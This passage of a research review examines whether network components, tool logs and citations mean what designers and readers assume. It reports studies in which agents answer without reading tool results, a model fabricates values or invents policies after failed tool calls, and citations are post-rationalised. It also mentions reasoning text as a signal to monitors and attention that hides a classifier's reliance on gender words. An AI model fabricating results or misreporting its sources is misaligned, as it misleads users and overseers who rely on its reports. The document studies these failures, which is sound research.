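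The GPT models usually read a second file instead, which they had told the simulator to write and which held the same results with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read the second file, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, which was wrong.

PHREEQC always gives the same result for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could re-run all 11,007 simulations that the agents had requested and see where each answer went wrong. GPT-5.2 computed the correct value at least as often when the report was in a file, but after seeing that value, it was less likely to give it as its answer (82.4%, compared with 94.4% when the report was in its context). The researchers also stopped GPT-5.2 after a simulation and continued the same run both ways, which gave an accuracy of 71.2% with the report in context and 61.8% with the table of contents.

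When told which file was authoritative, all three GPT models opened almost all the reports, and they answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the right value. Telling them to round correctly had no comparable effect. Even then, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 17 of 25 cases where cutting off digits led to it. The main problem was therefore which file the agents read, and a complete log can show this because opening a file is also a tool call.

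Search agents can similarly answer without reading the passages they find. They typically receive a list of passages with short extracts and must request the full text. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested a rule called READ-GATE, which rejects any answer given before the agent has read a passage and tells it to read one. The rule raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 percentage points across three datasets on questions that gpt-5-mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, had answered without reading a passage. On the hardest dataset, accuracy on these questions rose from 22.5% to 37.4%. Across all questions, the gain was 3.2 to 9.4 points.

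When Roh and Han put the same passages into the context without a request from the agent, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. So making a request may change how the agent continues, as well as what is in its context. The rule ensures that the log contains a read. The rise in accuracy suggests that reading helped overall, but doesn't show that any particular answer used the passage.

### Failures without an error message

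A log can sometimes show that an agent's answer was not based on a tool's output. If a banking tool returns "#Zx!!" as a balance and the agent reports $4,182.30, the figure did not come from the tool. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) created such cases by forcing gemini-2.5-flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value and instructing it to base its answer on the value returned. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented any value, even the garbled text, without a warning, or if it declined for a false reason, such as an invented policy.

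| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |

The rate was 14.1% over all 688 items in the main analysis, and still 10.2% without the instruction to rely on the tool. The model passed on errors that the tool reported, but failed when it had to detect the problem itself, especially if something occupied the place where the value should be. A larger model of the same family produced the labels, and Sethi and colleagues checked them against human labels on only 30 items.

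The best fix required the model to write a line before its answer giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to verify the output, with no failure status to report, reduced them only to 6.5%. Software can also check the status line. When the model wrote FAILED, more than 99% of its responses were honest, but when it left the line out, it fabricated a value nearly half the time. Sethi and colleagues found that none of the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks included instructions for what to do after a failed call. Adding the status line to three of those prompts cut dishonest responses by half to about four-fifths.

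### Citations as a record of reading

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection of documents and places the best passages in the model's context, much as the Differentiable Neural Computer read from its memory. That network's read weights recorded exactly what it retrieved. But a modern citation such as "[1]" is text that the model writes, and nothing in the architecture ties it to the passage that supplied the answer.

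*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the passage supports the statement. A correct citation is also *faithful* if the passage was in the context and causally influenced the statement. A model may generate the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, and then find a passage that agrees. The paper calls this *post-rationalization*. The citation can still be correct, so a reader who checks the passage will find nothing wrong.

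The researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of another document, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) if that document was unrelated, 57% if the model had originally judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had originally cited it for something else.

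Wallat and colleagues summarize their result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The experiment measured only how often a planted phrase was followed by a citation to the document containing it. Some of those documents might have been cited without the phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the missing control. They subtracted the rate at which the model cites the passage when nobody has planted anything:

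effect of planting = P(cite | phrase planted) − P(cite | nothing planted)

Khan and Bhuyan took four consecutive words from an answer by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and planted them in a text in its context. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the context.

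The control rate must be zero for retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the statement, because removing the planted words restores the original context. The effect was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but the combined rate for the three sets is closer to one in eight (145 of 1,123).

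The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation to the passage counts, the citation rate is 79% to 90% with planting but 100% in the control, because the experimenters chose passages that already had a citation. If only citations attached to the matching sentence count, the effect is 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 55% for such documents, but without a control of this kind.

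The experiment shows that a few matching words planted in a passage can determine where a citation goes, even when a passage with real support is available. But even the controlled figure doesn't quite measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The planted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. A citation that moves in the altered context also doesn't prove that the model had ignored the original source.

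Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, steps of the search, but did not score citations. None of the agents improved detectably. The only statistically clear change was that R-Search got worse on the web pages, rising from 2.9% to 5.9%. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so smaller improvements remain possible. It also gave every agent the same fixed passages, and the agents might cite differently when they search for themselves. Khan and Bhuyan propose planting phrases during training and penalizing citations that follow them, which would be a form of intermediate supervision, but they have not tested this.

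### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered simple factual questions. Each question came with one document, either a relevant one, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or an unrelated sentence of the same form. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. Van Dort and Heuss then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

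Many attention heads and other parts contributed to the citation. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and later layers passed this information to the same word in the question. The question was identical in both runs, yet swapping the internal values at that word could restore or prevent the citation. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may cite by matching names, through a process separate from the one that produces the answer.

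The evidence for name matching is good, but the evidence for separate processes is weaker because the study did not trace how the model produced the answer. Its unrelated documents also changed the name and the fact together. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would test whether a matching name is enough.

Strengthening the identified parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening another set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. These changes make citations appear more often where a reader would want them, but they don't make the answer depend on the document, so they can improve correctness without improving faithfulness.

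## How often the intended meaning held

The table lists components from LSTM gates to citations, with the meaning people gave each one and the strongest test of that meaning. "Held" means the results fitted the meaning in the settings tested, and "departed" means the component mostly did something else. "Held in part" covers everything in between, such as a meaning that held only for some models or words. Attention weights and experts have more than one row because people gave them different meanings or trained them differently.

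| Component | Intended meaning | Who stated it | Strongest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | Clears what the memory no longer needs | Designers | Replacement by its average in a Sokoban network | Held in part |
| Input and output gates | Keep out irrelevant inputs and hold back irrelevant memories | Designers | The same replacement | Held in part |
| External memory | Stores items and returns them on request | Designers | Csordás and Schmidhuber's repairs, followed by retraining | Held in part |
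| Attention weight in translation | The source word behind a translated word | Designers | Ghader and Monz's comparison with human alignments | Held in part |
| Supervised attention head | The same | Designers | Garg and colleagues' comparison with human alignments | Held |
| Attention weight in a classifier | The words that decided the prediction | Readers | Jain and Wallace's shuffling of the weights | Held in part |
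| Neural module | Performs the operation it is named after | Designers | Subramanian and colleagues' comparison with human labels | Departed |
| Concept score | The named concept and nothing else | Designers | Verghese and colleagues' corrections of single scores | Held in part |
| Experts as capacity | More weights without proportionally more computation | Designers | Shazeer and colleagues' models with 4 to 4,096 experts | Held |
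| Expert in a large model | Handles one subject | Mostly readers | Lasy and colleagues' sorting of the features that select an expert | Departed |
| Large weight on a sink token | The token matters to the current word | Readers | Fesser and colleagues' replacement of the value vector | Departed |
| Weight between layers | How much a layer used an earlier result | Readers | Javadov's removal of one source at a time | Departed |
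| Scratchpad | The steps that lead to the answer | Designers | Somov and colleagues' edits | Held in part |
| Reasoning text | Reveals misbehaviour to a monitor | Readers | Guan and colleagues' tests with added hints | Held in part |
| Tool log | The evidence behind the answer | Readers | Yang and colleagues' false tool outputs | Held in part |
| Citation | The passage behind the statement | Readers | Khan and Bhuyan's planted phrases | Held in part |

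Of the 16 intended meanings, two held, ten held in part and four did not. Those four are a quarter of this set, but that proportion cannot be generalized to all components.

### Why the table is not a rate

The number of rows is partly a matter of choice. Merging the two rows for experts would remove one of the two meanings that held, and giving each of BERT's 144 attention heads its own row would make the table almost entirely about those heads.

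The meanings that designers stated held more often than those that came mainly from readers. Of the designers' nine, two held, six held in part and one departed. Of the readers' seven, none held, four held in part and three departed. Designers tend to describe what a component computes, whereas readers want to know why the model gave its answer, which is harder to learn from any single component.

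Studies also measure different things, and the choice can reverse the impression they give. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six models that can request an enlarged crop of part of an image. They instead returned a crop from a random other place in the image and measured accuracy on five benchmarks. Two of the six models, DeepEyes and Thyme, hardly depended on the crops, because their accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on every benchmark. Judged by the drop in accuracy, Qwen3-VL-8B depended on them heavily, falling from 91.1% to 30.4% on the benchmark V*. But 56% of the individual crops it requested on V* made practically no difference.

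These results are compatible. Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when it was already almost certain of the right answer, and on those calls a wrong crop did no harm on average. On the remaining calls, the right answer's lead over its closest rival was 0.55 higher after the true crop than after a wrong one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the large fall in accuracy also came from runs in which the model identified the crops as wrong and kept requesting more until it reached the limit. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at that point, accuracy was still well below normal.

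Studies that count the same thing may still measure it differently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning texts, all from cases where a hint had influenced the model. Overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and by up to 43.4 points for one kind of hint. The order in which some models ranked also changed with the classifier.

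The number of unfaithful texts a study finds also depends on which cases it includes. In the benchmark that *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined, people had labelled 340 of 1,303 reasoning texts unfaithful. Of the unfaithful texts, 233 came with a wrong answer, so a study limited to right answers would have missed more than two thirds of them.

Researchers may be more likely to publish a surprising departure from the intended meaning than a case where the component works as expected. Suppose that 30 of 100 components depart, and that researchers publish 80% of the departures but only 20% of the other cases. The literature then contains 24 departures and 14 components that worked as intended, so departures make up 63% of published cases, although the true rate is 30%. If the two publication rates were swapped, departures would make up 6 of 62 published cases, or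 about 10%.

The 80% and 20% are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figures. There is evidence of a bias towards positive results in a neighbouring field, which uses machine learning to solve equations such as those of fluid flow. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) sampled 232 articles whose abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these abstracts, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones. Papers that introduce a component may be similarly biased towards reporting that it works as intended, while papers that test another team's component may be biased towards reporting that it doesn't, since that is usually the more striking finding. Most of the tests in the table are of the second kind.

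### Reviews that come close to a count

There appears to be no review that counts departures across components. The closest ones count something else.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations of machine learning models. They searched the titles of papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". Of the 606 papers they found, they kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model. Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, one in three supported it only with examples that looked convincing, and one in five included a study with users. This means that the original papers for roughly a hundred methods contained no systematic test that could have revealed a failure to work as intended.

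*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) covers only works that appeared after the 2019 exchange between Jain and Wallace on one side and Wiegreffe and Pinter on the other, and that explicitly relied on it. It lists 28 works but gives no totals for and against. Such totals would mean little, because most of the experiments used only one or two tasks, with different models. The selection rule would also skew them, because it leaves out everyone who used attention without joining the dispute.

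*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined whether ten papers on the internal workings of networks stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. Leaving these out may lead to wrong conclusions, but the study did not count how often components departed from their intended meaning. None of the ten papers had a section on assumptions, and five presented a test score as causal evidence without separately stating what would have to be true for the score to support a causal claim. Two people then independently coded a set of 30 papers from their titles and abstracts. Neither found a dedicated section in any of them, but they agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and do not offer their figures as an estimate for the whole field.

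### What a fair count would need

Designers would have to register the intended meaning of each component before training, so that no one could choose a meaning after seeing the results. It would also reduce publication bias if the study were a *registered report*, which a journal accepts for its question and methods and publishes whatever the result. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) discusses this format for machine learning.

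The count would also need a defined set of components, such as a random sample of all the attention heads in ten named models, rather than the heads that looked interesting. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a reported effect is an average over a population of intervention tests, and that this population depends partly on how the experimenters chose the components. With 100 components drawn independently, an observed rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With 16, the number of rows in the table, the margin would be about 22 points, even if they were a random sample. Heads from the same model share their training, so they are not fully independent, and a real study would need more of them to reach the same margin.

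The hardest requirement to meet is a single intervention test for every component. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight existing criteria, which differ even in how they change the input. Some delete the words that an explanation marks as important, some keep only those words, and others replace values with a neutral baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for claims about how networks work internally, but it has five dimensions, so counting how often the intended meaning held would still require a rule for combining them into one verdict.

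Editing is the best candidate for a shared test. It works well for a concept score, a rubric or a tool result, but less well for a half-closed input gate, because nobody has said how a translation should change if the gate closes further.

### Conditions that go with departure

Some conditions recur among the departures, but they often occur together. For example, neural modules trained only on answers were not supervised individually and could also be bypassed. Experiments that change one condition at a time are therefore better evidence of what causes a departure than comparisons between rows of the table.

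In several cases, a component departed from its intended meaning when the network could bypass it. The modules of Subramanian and colleagues improved once the count module no longer received the visual features. Language models gave answers that contradicted an edited program trace when they could work out the result from the program itself. Attention weights fit this pattern too. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) finds that the largest weights often have little effect on the decision, and that weights seem more helpful when the hidden states have not yet mixed in information from other words. Bibal and colleagues describe two attempts to undo this mixing. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states distinct, and Tutek and Šnajder tied each hidden state more closely to its own word. Both changes made the attention weights more faithful, which is good evidence that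 the mixing was part of the reason they had been unfaithful.

A network may also leave a bypass, a route around the component, unused. Qwen3-235B followed edited chemistry rubrics as often as its own, although it could still see the student's answer. Ternovtsii and Bilak's expert for place words affected the output even though information could bypass it through the residual stream. A component can also depart from its intended meaning when there is no bypass. Concept scores leaked information beyond their intended concepts even in models whose second stage received only those scores.

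**Some components depart from their intended meaning because they have to satisfy a constraint.** Attention sinks are the clearest case, since the softmax forces attention weights to sum to one. The sinks almost disappeared when Ran-Milo replaced the softmax, and shrank greatly when Qiu and colleagues made it possible to switch off each head. Load balancing is a likely reason why a multilingual model had no experts for particular languages. But in one study of task routing, the router spread each task over many experts with or without a balancing loss. Mamba, which has no softmax attention, still showed a milder concentration of weights. The softmax did little harm when a translation system was producing a number, because most of the weight fell on the aligned source words. The constraint seems to matter most when no available token is relevant.

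Intermediate supervision brought attention heads closer to word alignments and modules closer to the functions their names describe. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that training on final answers alone also leads some models to request crops they do not use. Some components did well without intermediate supervision, such as the external memories that reversed sequences.

Other components departed from their intended meaning even though they were trained to match it. Concept scores carried information beyond their concepts, although every training example had concept labels. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) describes attention weights trained to match human judgements. On one dataset, people preferred these weights in 34.7% of comparisons and weights without this training in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But checking words in order of their trained weights would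 have taken about 17 attempts to find the most influential word, which was worse than checking in random order.

Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on data where gender revealed the answer, and penalized attention to words that indicate gender, such as pronouns. The classifiers kept using those words, but the attention map no longer highlighted them, and users wrongly concluded that the classifiers were unbiased.

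The fully bypassed egg network shows how this can happen, because it would satisfy the extra training term perfectly without using its tray count. This kind of supervision controls a component's value but not what the rest of the network does with it. This may be why the gain from both isolating the words and supervising the image modules was larger than the sum of their separate gains.

A component may contribute little when the model can solve the task without it. DeepEyes was about as accurate without its crop tool as with it, and wrong crops hardly affected it. Guo and colleagues found that Thyme's tool corrected 2.7% of answers about real-world images and made 6.3% wrong. On the 123 mathematical questions where Thyme called the tool, the tool corrected 22.0% of answers and made 3.3% wrong, presumably because exact calculation is harder without a tool.

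The evidence from classifiers with attention is mixed. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) finds that shuffling the attention weights usually left predictions correct when the input was a single text, such as a film review. A review often contains several words that reveal the verdict, so the model doesn't need any particular set of weights. The paper also finds that when the model had to relate two texts, the weights reflected the basis for its output. But Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled weights in tasks with two texts, including question answering, and found little change.

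The strongest exceptions come from the study of image crops. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 80.1% of the questions in one benchmark correctly both with and without the crop tool. When the tool returned wrong crops, accuracy fell to 59.3%. The model therefore relied on the crops when it had them, even though it was just as accurate without them.
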